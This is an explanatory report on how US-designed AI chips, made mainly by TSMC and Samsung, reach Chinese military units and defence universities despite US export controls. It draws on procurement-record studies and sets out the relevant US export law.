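# Why US-designed AI chips made in Taiwan and South Korea reach the Chinese military despite export restrictions

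## How the chips are made and how the Chinese military buys

AI chips are processors suited to training or running artificial intelligence systems. US companies design most of the advanced ones, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them or their memory. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China, in part to keep them from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces. PLA units and the universities that do research for them have continued to request these chips by name in public purchase notices and to choose suppliers who promise to deliver them. The reasons begin with how many firms and countries handle a chip before it is used and how the Chinese military buys, and they also include US law and its enforcement.

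### The kinds of AI chip

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first built them to draw video game images, which requires thousands of small calculations at the same time, and training an AI model requires much the same. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture, which suits specialised equipment that a maker produces in small numbers or expects to alter. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), is built for a fixed task, which makes it less flexible but faster and lower in power use.

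*Silicon Twist*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of Chinese military purchase records from 2020, found that nearly all the identifiable AI chips came from four US designers: Nvidia, Xilinx (now part of AMD), Intel and Microsemi. It found no public order for a high-end AI chip of Chinese design. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) treats Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon as the leading US designers. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so a buyer who wants to own the hardware will mostly be choosing between Nvidia and AMD products.

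### From California to the server rack

Nvidia released the A100, a data-centre GPU, in May 2020. No other model appears in more Chinese military and government purchase records, according to *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the corporate-intelligence firm WireScreen's summary of its own research. Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designed the A100 but owns no chip factory. The *Business* section of its February 2026 annual report describes a "fabless" strategy in which outside suppliers make the wafers and assemble, test and package the products, while Nvidia concentrates on design, quality assurance, marketing and customer support.

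The design files go to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a company that makes chips designed by other firms. TSMC prints many copies of the design onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, and cuts it into separate dies. For the A100, it used its 7-nanometre process, which put 54 billion transistors on each die, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 30-Series Ampere Architecture Deep Dive*. Few designers have an alternative to TSMC. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at roughly 90 percent.

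A processor die needs fast memory beside it, and much of that memory comes from South Korea as stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In Taiwan, TSMC joins the processor and memory using a packaging method called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). It places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that carries data between them over short, dense connections. Epoch AI explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Nearly every major AI chip now depends on CoWoS.

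Contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet and Taiwan's Hon Hai and Wistron then assemble and test the finished products. Nvidia sells many of these to server makers, system integrators and distributors, who resell them. Nvidia has limited knowledge of where they end up. In *Segment Information*, a note to its fiscal 2026 accounts, it could only estimate that 76 percent of the data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

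The chip does not have to enter the United States at any point in this sequence. In February 2026, an unusual US government licence allowed Nvidia to ship small quantities of the H200, a later data-centre GPU, to particular Chinese customers, on condition that the chips were first inspected in the United States. Nvidia noted that they would therefore incur a 25 percent tariff on import. This extra import would not have been necessary if the chips already passed through the country. Some advanced chips do now begin production in the United States, at TSMC's first Arizona factory, which produces 4-nanometre chips. Nvidia is also extending its mainly Asian supply chain into the United States and Latin America.

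### What South Korea contributes

South Korean companies supply memory for processors that TSMC makes, and one of them, Samsung, also makes some US-designed processors outright.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of several dies of ordinary working memory stacked vertically, which lets it move data far faster than separate memory chips can. Nvidia buys it from all three main producers, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. HBM is the most expensive part of the chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory grew from about half of the leading US designers' component costs at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. The South Korean suppliers remain central to Nvidia's plans. In August 2026 Nvidia announced a multiyear technology partnership with SK Hynix, and Samsung supplies the newest generation, HBM4, for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform (TrendForce,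 2026). Producers also sell HBM separately, so South Korean memory can reach China without a US-designed processor. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US controls restricted the trade.

Samsung's foundry business made the processors for a generation of Nvidia's consumer graphics cards. According to an Nvidia whitepaper, one of these processors, the GA102, is made with a custom version of Samsung's 8-nanometre technology. The GA102 is used in the GeForce RTX 3080 and 3090 gaming cards, the RTX A6000 workstation card and the A40 data-centre GPU. Even the gaming cards count as AI chips, because they contain tensor cores, circuits that speed up the training and running of neural networks. Nvidia sold all these products under the same generation name, Ampere, as the TSMC-made A100, so the foundry that made a chip can't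 be identified from the generation name alone.

Samsung also makes the Orin processor in Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin and Orin NX modules, which are compact computers for robots and other machines that have to run AI on board. *NVIDIA Orin System-on-Chip* (Ditty, 2022), a slide presentation for Nvidia, lists the processor's manufacturing process as Samsung's 8-nanometre and the modules' power draw as 10 to 60 watts.

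Nvidia still uses Samsung as a foundry. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that Samsung was making the Groq 3, a chip for running trained models quickly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jensen Huang Announces "Samsung Foundry to Manufacture 'Groq 3'"* (2026). SamMobile (2026) reports that Samsung makes the chip at its Pyeongtaek campus in South Korea. A selling point of the first Groq chip was that manufacturers could make and package it entirely in the United States. Its rivals relied on Taiwan for logic and packaging and on Korea for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

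### Who buys for the Chinese military

Several organisations buy for the PLA. In 2016 the leadership broke up the General Armaments Department, which had long run research, development and procurement. *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?* (Liao and Arostegui, 2026) describes the system that replaced it, with an Equipment Development Department and a Logistics Support Department at the centre and the individual services running their own acquisition programmes. The buyers in WireScreen's records accordingly include the Cyberspace Force, the Rocket Force, the Joint Logistics Support Force and the National University of Defense Technology, which the PLA runs.

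State-owned defence groups are another set of buyers. Ten of them dominate the arms industry, including China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes radars and command systems. These groups sell to the PLA but also buy components themselves, so CSET's researchers included their orders in the 2020 study.

Defence universities sit between the civilian and military sectors. The best known are the Seven Sons of National Defence: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. The civilian Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees them, but McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, counted 114 AI-related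 PLA contracts that the seven won in 2023 and 2024. A GPU in one of their laboratories may support research for a military unit even though the unit does not possess the chip.

The PLA can also acquire chips as part of finished AI systems. CSET observed that it often buys these systems from universities and private companies, which also use US-designed chips.

### From tender to delivery

An open purchase begins with a tender, a published request to buy. The PLA set up a website for weapons procurement, weain.mil.cn, where private firms could register alongside state ones (Shine, *China launches website on military weaponry procurement*). It first used the site for open, competitive bidding in 2015, to buy goods worth about 90 million yuan. The five winners included both military and civilian suppliers (People's Daily Online, *PLA weaponry procurement costs 'significantly' less*, 2015). Online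 tenders have since become routine. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months. The PLA was surprisingly frank in them about what it wanted, probably to attract companies that had never worked for it.

Suppliers submit bids and expert evaluators compare them, often with an outside tendering company acting as the PLA's agent. One such agent, China Far East International Tendering, presented itself as a civilian contractor but was a CETC subsidiary, Liao and Arostegui note. It was disqualified from military procurement over what the PLA saw as "serious risks" of leaked secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's military disqualifies procurement company for 'serious risks' of leaked secrets*. In December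 2025, the PLA publicly asked for tip-offs about irregular air force purchasing, including the choice of bidding agents, The Star's *China's military calls for tip-offs as it targets corruption* (2025) reported.

The PLA then publishes an award notice with the winner's name and, in about three-quarters of the notices McFaul and colleagues collected, the price. Liao and Arostegui found that the PLA releases almost no information about how suppliers carry out their contracts. A tender is therefore evidence that a buyer wanted a chip, and an award is evidence that a supplier agreed to provide it, but neither proves that the chip was delivered.

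The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes a contract that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology awarded for a communications management platform with four A100s. The supplier, Unigroup Guoxin, was not an authorised Nvidia distributor as of June 2026. Even a good record like this one, which identifies the buyer, seller, model and quantity, does not show that the chips were delivered. The buyer is also a state-owned civilian institute, not a military unit. WireScreen's announcement that the PLA "has been acquiring" restricted chips claims more than such records can show. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, an article on the same research, more carefully notes that the records do not indicate whether the controlled items ultimately reached the military.

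Public notices also leave out secret purchases. Between March and December 2020, the PLA awarded nearly 2,000 classified contracts, any of which might have involved AI products, according to the CSET study, as reported in Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*.

WireScreen traced 374 firms connected to the transactions it examined. The suppliers ranged from publicly listed companies to one-employee shells that existed only to bid for a single buyer. Military units frequently asked for Nvidia processors inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon or Inspur, so that the purchase looked domestic on paper.

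### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of using civilian companies, universities and research institutes to strengthen the armed forces. Deng Xiaoping's 1978 strategy had instead encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defence policy. McFaul and colleagues describe its aims as passing civilian technology to the PLA and opening military contracts to more competition. Beijing now uses the term less in public, but the goals have not visibly changed.

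Researchers disagree about how far China has opened military procurement to civilian firms. Liao and Arostegui stress that licensing, secrecy rules and the privileges of state-owned groups had left only about 2,000 civilian firms approved as defence suppliers by 2019. McFaul and colleagues found wider participation. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024, 243 were firms that reported no state ownership. These firms won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions did.

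These accounts can be reconciled. The average contract was worth about $747,000 for a state-owned company and $170,000 for a firm without reported state ownership, so the newcomers win many contracts, but smaller ones on average. McFaul and colleagues also relied on what firms published about their own ownership, and Liao and Arostegui warn that many supposedly private defence suppliers are subsidiaries of state groups. Either way, the PLA can buy through many commercial firms. The great majority of those in the study were not under US sanctions, so a seller who checks their names against a US list will usually find no match.

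### The legal terms and the four routes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

- An export is a shipment of goods, or a transfer of technology, out of the United States.
- A reexport, as BIS's *Reexport* defines it, is chiefly a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another.
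- An in-country transfer, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer (in-country)*, is a change of end user or end use inside one foreign country.
- A licence is permission from BIS for a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid.
- The Entity List names organisations to which nobody may supply controlled goods without such a licence.

The middle two of these transactions matter most for a chip that never enters the United States. Whether US rules cover a foreign-made GPU often depends on the foreign direct product rule. If they do cover it, a shipment from Taiwan to a distributor in Singapore is a reexport. A later sale by a civilian company in Shenzhen to a PLA unit in Beijing is an in-country transfer, which does not go through customs.

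The Chinese military can get chips, or the use of them, by four routes. Nvidia or another designer may lawfully sell chips to a customer in China, who resells them. Smugglers may bring them in through a third country by falsely declaring who will use them or where. A blacklisted Chinese company may have a front company order chips from a foundry. Or the chips may stay in somebody else's data centre while the user rents their computing power. ByteDance and Alibaba, both civilian firms, train models on US-designed chips in third countries, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. Military-linked users have also tried renting. CNAS's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023) cites reports that blacklisted organisations, including China's top nuclear weapons laboratory, had gained access to restricted chips through a mixture of smuggling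 and cloud rental.

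## What Chinese purchase records show

Chinese military buyers were ordering US-designed AI chips before the United States restricted them. CSET's *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 purchase records that military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. It found 24 public contracts for AI chips and identified 97 individual chips in them. Only 11 of the contracts stated a quantity, according to Wccftech, so the buyers probably ordered more than 97.

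These buyers gave their contracts to seven Chinese intermediaries rather than dealing directly with chip designers. None of the seven was on a US list of restricted end users, and CSET concluded that probably none of the chips had needed an export licence from any government. The trade in 2020 was therefore small, apparently legal and in commercial hardware. CSET could not establish whether the chips arrived, but it judged the suppliers capable of delivering them.

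In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, slower versions that stayed within the limits. BIS restricted those too in October 2023 (Burgiss 2025, *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*). Purchase records for these chips from after those dates therefore concern goods that Nvidia could no longer freely sell to anyone in China.

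### What military units asked for

The largest collection of records is WireScreen's. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found more than 540 that name a specific AI chip. WireScreen counted the A100 in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

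These figures count documents, not chips or completed purchases. The total of 177 also combines requests for chips that Nvidia could still sell in China, such as the A100 in 2021, with requests for chips it could not, such as the A100 in 2024. The 70 records for the A800 date from the roughly twelve months when it was legal to sell. The 75 records for the H100 and H800 are better evidence of demand under the controls, although some of the H800 records may also predate the ban on that chip.

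Costello wrote detailed case studies of twenty of the procurements, which show more clearly than the totals who wanted the chips. The Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and reconnaissance, was the largest buyer among the PLA's services, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). In January 2024, one of its Beijing units sought four servers with A100s that had to run hashcat, a program that uses GPUs to guess passwords at high speed. In 2023, another cyber unit sought A100s and A800s together with security appliances from the US companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Juniper. WireScreen thinks that order was meant to equip a range for practising attacks. This is plausible, since attackers need copies of the systems they expect to face, but a unit that defends networks could place a similar order.

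The PLA's National University of Defense Technology, on the Entity List since 2015, awarded by far the largest contract in the study to Digital China, a distributor listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. The contract was for a cluster of 474 servers and was priced at 395.99 million yuan (about $55 million), or roughly 835,000 yuan per server. WireScreen's announcement gives no chip model for the cluster, so nobody can calculate the number of Nvidia processors from the price alone.

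The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a Cyberspace Force research institute that the United States blacklisted in 2019 for developing military supercomputers, appeared to have more trouble getting chips after the controls of 2022 and 2023. Some of its tenders failed, and it had to republish them in another form. Costello told The New York Times that the military took about a year to adapt by lowering some technical requirements and bringing in new kinds of supplier. Failed tenders also complicate the counts, because a unit that advertises the same purchase twice leaves two records and may still have no chips.

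In 2026 CSET returned to the subject with McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which drew on thousands of newer AI-related documents that the PLA had published over three years. They included hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Most of the requests for computing power were for chips to install on the buyer's own premises, though a few units wanted to rent. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which can help predict how an object will look to radar and heat sensors. It planned to use language models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. In July 2025 another buyer requested a server with H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the second round of controls. The buyer said the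 server was for a simulated "demonstration and verification system", which McFaul and Bresnick think could be used to model weapons, among many other things.

Public documents are not enough to estimate how many US chips the PLA uses, and many of the documents required domestic technology. They do show that some units still preferred US chips for particular jobs in 2025, despite official pressure to buy Chinese ones.

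Other searches of the PLA's notices found similar requests. Three buyers wanted at least eight H20s each to run the full version of DeepSeek's R1 model, according to Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*. Another wanted four RTX 6000 workstation cards for a system to support "intelligent decision-making", and a pilot project for a robot dog required one of Nvidia's Jetson modules, some of which have Samsung-made processors. In August 2025, the PLA Air Force Medical University in Xi'an published a tender for eight H200s to train language models for medical AI and biosurveillance, according to Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips*.

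A few buyers set conditions on the packaging or authenticity of the chips. One notice for H100s required delivery in the original packaging and installation on site. Burgiss, who works for the data company Exovera, found a January 2025 announcement in which the logistics department of the Central Military Commission, China's top military body, said it intended to buy a server with eight H100s and wanted "genuine licensed products". Buyers have reason to set such conditions when the manufacturer cannot sell to them and they rely on unofficial resellers, who may offer used or altered cards. Burgiss counts this announcement, and an earlier one from July 2024, among China's purchases of restricted chips. But a notice of intent is weaker evidence of a purchase than a contract award, because it comes before the supplier is chosen and often before the tender.

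### What defence universities bought

The defence universities' notices often give the supplier, model and price, which makes their purchases easier to document than those of military units. The clearest recent case is Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, one of the Seven Sons, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites and has been on the US Entity List since 2001. The Reuters report *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) cites a record dated 21 October 2026 for two H200s, for a total of 874,700 yuan (about $123,000). A local company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, supplied them to the university's management school rather than to one of its weapons laboratories.

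Baptista reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026, several of which list both a quantity and a total price. Dividing the total price by the quantity gives rough unit prices for restricted chips inside China.

| Buyer | Chips | Total (yuan) | Per chip (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200 | 874,700 | 437,350 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100 | 769,800 | 256,600 |
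| Beihang University | 4 A800 | 489,000 | 122,250 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100 | 344,000 | 86,000 |
| A public institution in Shenzhen | 6 A100 | 484,800 | 80,800 |

Of the buyers, only Northwestern Polytechnical and Beihang belong to the Seven Sons. The prices are approximate, because a contract may also cover installation, a warranty or other parts. Even so, the newer and more powerful chips cost far more, as they would in an ordinary market. The exception is Beihang, which paid more for each A800 than other buyers paid for an A100, although the A800 is a slowed-down A100. Differences in memory size or condition could explain this, or Beihang's contract may have included more than the chips. An A100 still sold for more than 80,000 yuan (over $11,000) six years after Nvidia released it.

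Beihang's four A800s date from April 2026. A month earlier, the university published a notice that it had bought a machine-learning workstation with four A100s, built on a system from Super Micro, a server maker in San Jose, California. Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons, announced in July 2025 that it had bought a Super Micro system with eight A100s. Baptista could not determine how either university had obtained its system. Two civilian universities also bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips. Two more universities, one of them linked to the military, tried to make similar purchases, but it is unclear whether they succeeded.

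These four purchases by Beihang, Harbin and Northwestern Polytechnical total eighteen chips. A laboratory can do useful work with eight GPUs, but companies that train the leading AI models use tens of thousands. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs With Ties to Military* identifies at least seven military-linked universities that sought to buy or rent H200s from June 2025 onwards. Many of the requests were similarly small, for a single server with eight GPUs. Bloomberg found no evidence that any of the seven had succeeded, or that anyone had broken US export rules.

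Bloomberg also found, in records going back to 2011, more than 25 universities and laboratories with defence ties that were using older Nvidia chips or trying to get them. Six were on the US blacklist. Several blacklisted institutions said on their own websites that they already had such chips. This is better evidence of possession than a tender, but it doesn't show a violation, because they may have acquired the chips before any restriction applied. In November 2026, CNN reported that at least six blacklisted universities had said they bought restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, two of them within the previous few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

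*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (C4ADS, 2026) covers a wider group of institutions. In procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, C4ADS found that universities and research institutes had procured at least 56 restricted US-designed AI chips worth 11,942,350 yuan (about $1.7 million), or about 213,000 yuan per chip. The buyers were in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents and says the total almost certainly understates the true volume.

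The military connection is looser in this study than in the Seven Sons cases. C4ADS says that most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry, but such ties can be indirect. Shanghai Maritime University, for example, has supplied a ship design institute owned by a state defence group. The university published a tender for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, and it had not yet chosen a supplier. Peking University's medical campus ordered restricted Nvidia networking equipment, which links chips into a larger system, for a hospital AI platform. C4ADS argues that the institutions use their academic status to justify imports and to hide links with military and intelligence bodies, but these examples would look the same if the buyers wanted the equipment only for the port and the hospital.

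In an earlier review for a New York Times investigation, C4ADS examined more than 100,000 procurement documents. It reported that some of the buyers were on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation, while others were large state-affiliated universities or laboratories. Civilian universities are also substantial buyers. WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) examined 54 procurement records from seven months of purchases by Tsinghua University in Beijing, which is not one of the Seven Sons. Tsinghua acquired A100s, H100s and the RTX 5090, a newer gaming card. A reseller that supplies a defence university can therefore sustain its business through much larger civilian sales of the same goods.

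### How suppliers inside China fill an order

These purchases are public partly because they are legal in China. US rules bar Nvidia and its partners from selling the restricted chips to China, directly or through third parties, but buying and selling them on the mainland breaks no Chinese law, according to Reuters' *Tech war*. A university in Xi'an can therefore name the H200 in a notice, and a local shop can bid to supply it, without either having to hide it from the Chinese authorities.

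Most of the known sellers are small. The Reuters article covered tenders fulfilled between November 2023 and February 2024 for servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Taiwan's Gigabyte and containing restricted Nvidia chips. All eleven sellers were little-known Chinese retailers. Baptista could not find contact details for Shaanxi Bosuan, which won the order for the two H200s. C4ADS also found that regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the university purchases.

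WireScreen found several recurring patterns among the suppliers it traced, which included shell companies. Some suddenly increased their registered capital, in one case 64-fold, which would help a tiny firm look substantial enough to bid. One company switched from food trading to GPU distribution in a single day. Other suppliers changed ownership at times that coincided with the buyer's procurement cycle. If the US government blacklists a firm of this kind, its owners can cheaply register another before the next tender. WireScreen does not claim that Nvidia knew of these suppliers' transactions.

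The reseller then has to find the chips, and at least some resellers can do so quickly. In July 2024 Tsinghua University chose Nanjing Gezhiwu Technology to supply H800 cards, nine months after the United States had banned their sale to China. Burgiss found that the contract called for delivery within ten working days of signing. A supplier who accepts that deadline probably has the cards in stock or knows a dealer in China who does, because two weeks would leave little time to import them through a third country.

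Many chip orders are also hard to find because they are part of larger contracts, so a search of contract titles for chip names will miss them. In late 2022 a PLA signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a construction contract worth 2.56 million yuan, about $354,000, to the Liaoning Post and Telecom Planning and Design Institute. The contract required the builder to supply four Nvidia workstations, The Wire China reported. C4ADS found restricted GPUs in large university orders that covered many products and vendors. Buyers who bundle purchases this way may not be trying to hide the chips, since a new computer laboratory needs furniture and cabling as well as processors.

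Military units could pass off a Sugon or Inspur server with Nvidia chips inside as a domestic purchase. Other buyers have described the chip itself as "domestic". The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, published a study in April 2026 of tenders from at least seven Chinese institutions, and Live in the Future's *Chinese Universities Ordered 'Domestic' AI Chips. The Specs Only Match Nvidia's H200* summarises its findings. Several universities asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, which are the H200's specifications. Huawei's Ascend 910B, a Chinese chip, has 64 gigabytes and about 1.8 terabytes per second. China National Nuclear Corporation, a state-owned company, used a related method in October 2025, naming the H20 but specifying performance well above what an H20 can deliver. Jilin University and Zhejiang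 University of Technology openly named the H200 in their documents.

Buyers may word these records more to satisfy Chinese regulators than to mislead American investigators. The regulators want public institutions to buy Chinese chips, so a purchasing officer who prefers Nvidia has a reason to make the paperwork look domestic. This also makes the records harder for American investigators to use.

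Larger and better-connected suppliers are also involved. Nvidia's website lists more than 120 Chinese companies as partners, including distributors, server makers and resellers that build its products into complete systems. In July 2026 The Wire China compared that list with WireScreen's database of procurement records. At least 23 partners, around a fifth, had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that the United States had blacklisted for military ties. Their customers included five of the Seven Sons, subsidiaries of three of China's largest defence contractors, and a PLA unit. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan, or $250,000.

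Amax Information Technologies, in Suzhou, won contracts from four of the Seven Sons defence universities between 2023 and July 2026, more than any other partner. The contracts were worth more than 7 million yuan in total. The largest, from Nanjing University of Science and Technology, was worth 3.25 million yuan and covered servers with chips that matched Nvidia specifications. Amax's parent company trades on the Taiwanese stock market and lists its headquarters as Fremont, California. The partner that supplied the PLA unit, Shanghai Pusai Electronics, was much smaller and reported 13 employees. It won a 90,000-yuan order in 2024 for a workstation for a unit under the Academy of Military Sciences. The company said on its website that it made servers compatible with the A100 and H100.

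It is unknown how much of this business involved Nvidia chips. Some tenders asked for them by name or by specification, but The Wire China could not confirm that each deal included them, or that Amax and Shanghai Pusai fulfilled their contracts. Sellers within China can also legally supply blacklisted universities with some of Nvidia's less powerful products. One partner, Shandong Yiran Information Technology, said that none of its military contracts had included Nvidia products and that its agreements with Nvidia forbade such sales. Nvidia said that any company can join the partner network and that members do not necessarily receive products from Nvidia.

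SinoInfo, a Beijing reseller, displays a letter in which an Nvidia executive approves it to sell data-centre products in mainland China, subject to restrictions on end users and end uses. Below the letter, SinoInfo lists two state-owned missile and space groups among its partners. In 2022 another firm with Nvidia's "elite" status, Sitonholy of Tianjin, won a 780,000-yuan contract to supply processing accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit in Guangdong. The US government sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring US goods to support the PLA's modernisation. Nvidia told The Wire China that it had done no business with Sitonholy for several years.

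Nvidia's list can also include companies with links to firms that the United States has already blacklisted. Changkuai Computing, a Beijing partner that says it was founded in 2023, has a website registration number that belongs to Hygon, a blacklisted chip maker whose top shareholder is Sugon. The three inventors on Changkuai's patent applications have the same names as inventors on Sugon's. The Wire China found these connections in public databases, and none of the companies replied to its questions. The connections do not prove that Sugon controls Changkuai, but a supplier could discover them before accepting a partner.

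### Deliveries, totals and origins

Costello told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military, but award notices, including those from universities, do not prove delivery. Baptista writes that Northwestern Polytechnical "bought" its two H200s, but EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) pointed out that the notice of 21 October gives only the result of the selection and does not confirm delivery or the cards' origin.

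Even so, many of the chips probably arrive. Chinese law requires public procurement agencies to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. Buyers have also kept returning to the same kind of reseller for years, which would be unlikely if the goods never came. Researchers sometimes describe the hardware they use, too. Reuters found that scientists at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and three universities had reported training a model on four H200s in a November 2025 paper, and that a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University had advertised that his laboratory owned eight. These are civilian institutions, and the scientists may have rented their four chips, but the statements confirm that H200s were available in China before the United States allowed any sales of them there. Military units rarely publish such details about their equipment.

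The studies' figures cannot be added together because WireScreen counted documents, C4ADS counted chips and The Wire China counted suppliers. The periods also overlap, so the same purchase may appear in more than one study. None of the later counts includes classified contracts, which CSET also could not examine in 2020. Some public records hide the buyer's name, which usually means the buyer is a sensitive state organisation, according to The Wire China. The known purchases are therefore a minimum for what Chinese institutions have ordered, and there is no way to tell how much higher the real figure is.

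The records contain the least information about how a chip entered China. A notice names the last seller, who may have bought the chip from a wholesaler who bought it from somebody else. A dealer could have acquired older models innocently, by importing A100s before October 2022 or A800s before October 2023 and keeping them in stock, or by buying them second-hand. Reuters could not rule this out for the eleven retailers it identified in 2024.

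That explanation is less plausible for the H200, which came onto the market after the controls that covered it. Any H200 that reached China before January 2026, when the United States began to license some sales to Chinese customers, arrived outside lawful trade. The source of the two that Northwestern Polytechnical ordered in October 2026 is less clear. A smuggler might have brought them in, or a licensed Chinese customer might have resold them, although the licensing policy excludes blacklisted universities. The university's notice names Shaanxi Bosuan as the supplier but no one further up the supply chain.

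## How US law reaches a chip made abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence only for an item that is "subject to the EAR", meaning that the US Export Administration Regulations apply to it. The regulations can apply even when a Taiwanese firm sells a Taiwanese-made GPU to a buyer in Singapore, depending on the chip's origin, its US content, the tools that made it and where it is going. Under § 734.9, the seller must settle whether a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR. An item that is may still not need a licence, so the seller must then check the item's classification, destination, end use and end user.

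### When a foreign-made chip is subject to the EAR

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover all goods inside the United States, including those in transit, and all US-origin goods anywhere in the world. An American design does not give a chip US origin, so the Taiwanese-made A100 is not covered on that basis. Any H200 that Nvidia routes through the United States for inspection is covered because it is in the country. A die from TSMC's Arizona factory is also covered.

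A foreign-made product is also subject to the EAR if its share of controlled US content exceeds a threshold known as the de minimis level. The level is 25 percent of the product's value for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for a few, such as Iran and North Korea. Only US content that would itself need a licence for that destination counts towards the share. If a Taiwanese company sold a $200,000 machine to China, the machine would be subject to the EAR on this ground if it contained $60,000 of such parts (30 percent), but not if it contained $40,000 (20 percent).

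This calculation rarely gives BIS authority over a GPU. It counts a physical product's US components and any US software sold with them, but not the know-how behind the design. The US share of an A100 with a Taiwanese die and South Korean memory is probably well below 25 percent, although no public parts list gives the exact figure.

The foreign direct product rule fills most of this gap. A direct product is the immediate result of using a technology or a piece of software, and the rule gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) authority over some foreign-made direct products of American technology. There are several such rules, which BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out in a table. The one for AI chips is the advanced computing rule, § 734.9(h), which applies to a chip only if it meets both a product test and a destination test.

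To meet the product test, a chip must belong to a listed category, chiefly 3A090, which covers high-performance chips. It must also either be the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, or come from a factory where at least one essential machine, which can be testing equipment, is the direct product of listed US technology or software. The machine can be made in Malaysia or Japan, as long as its design is based on the listed US technology. TSMC and Samsung both rely on equipment from the US companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so in practice every advanced chip they make meets this second requirement.

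The destination test has changed more than once. In the version that applied from November 2023, a chip met the test if the seller knew the chip was going to a country in certain groups on BIS's lists, or to a company anywhere in the world with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, and China, including Hong Kong, is one of them. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape the rule by ignoring obvious signs.

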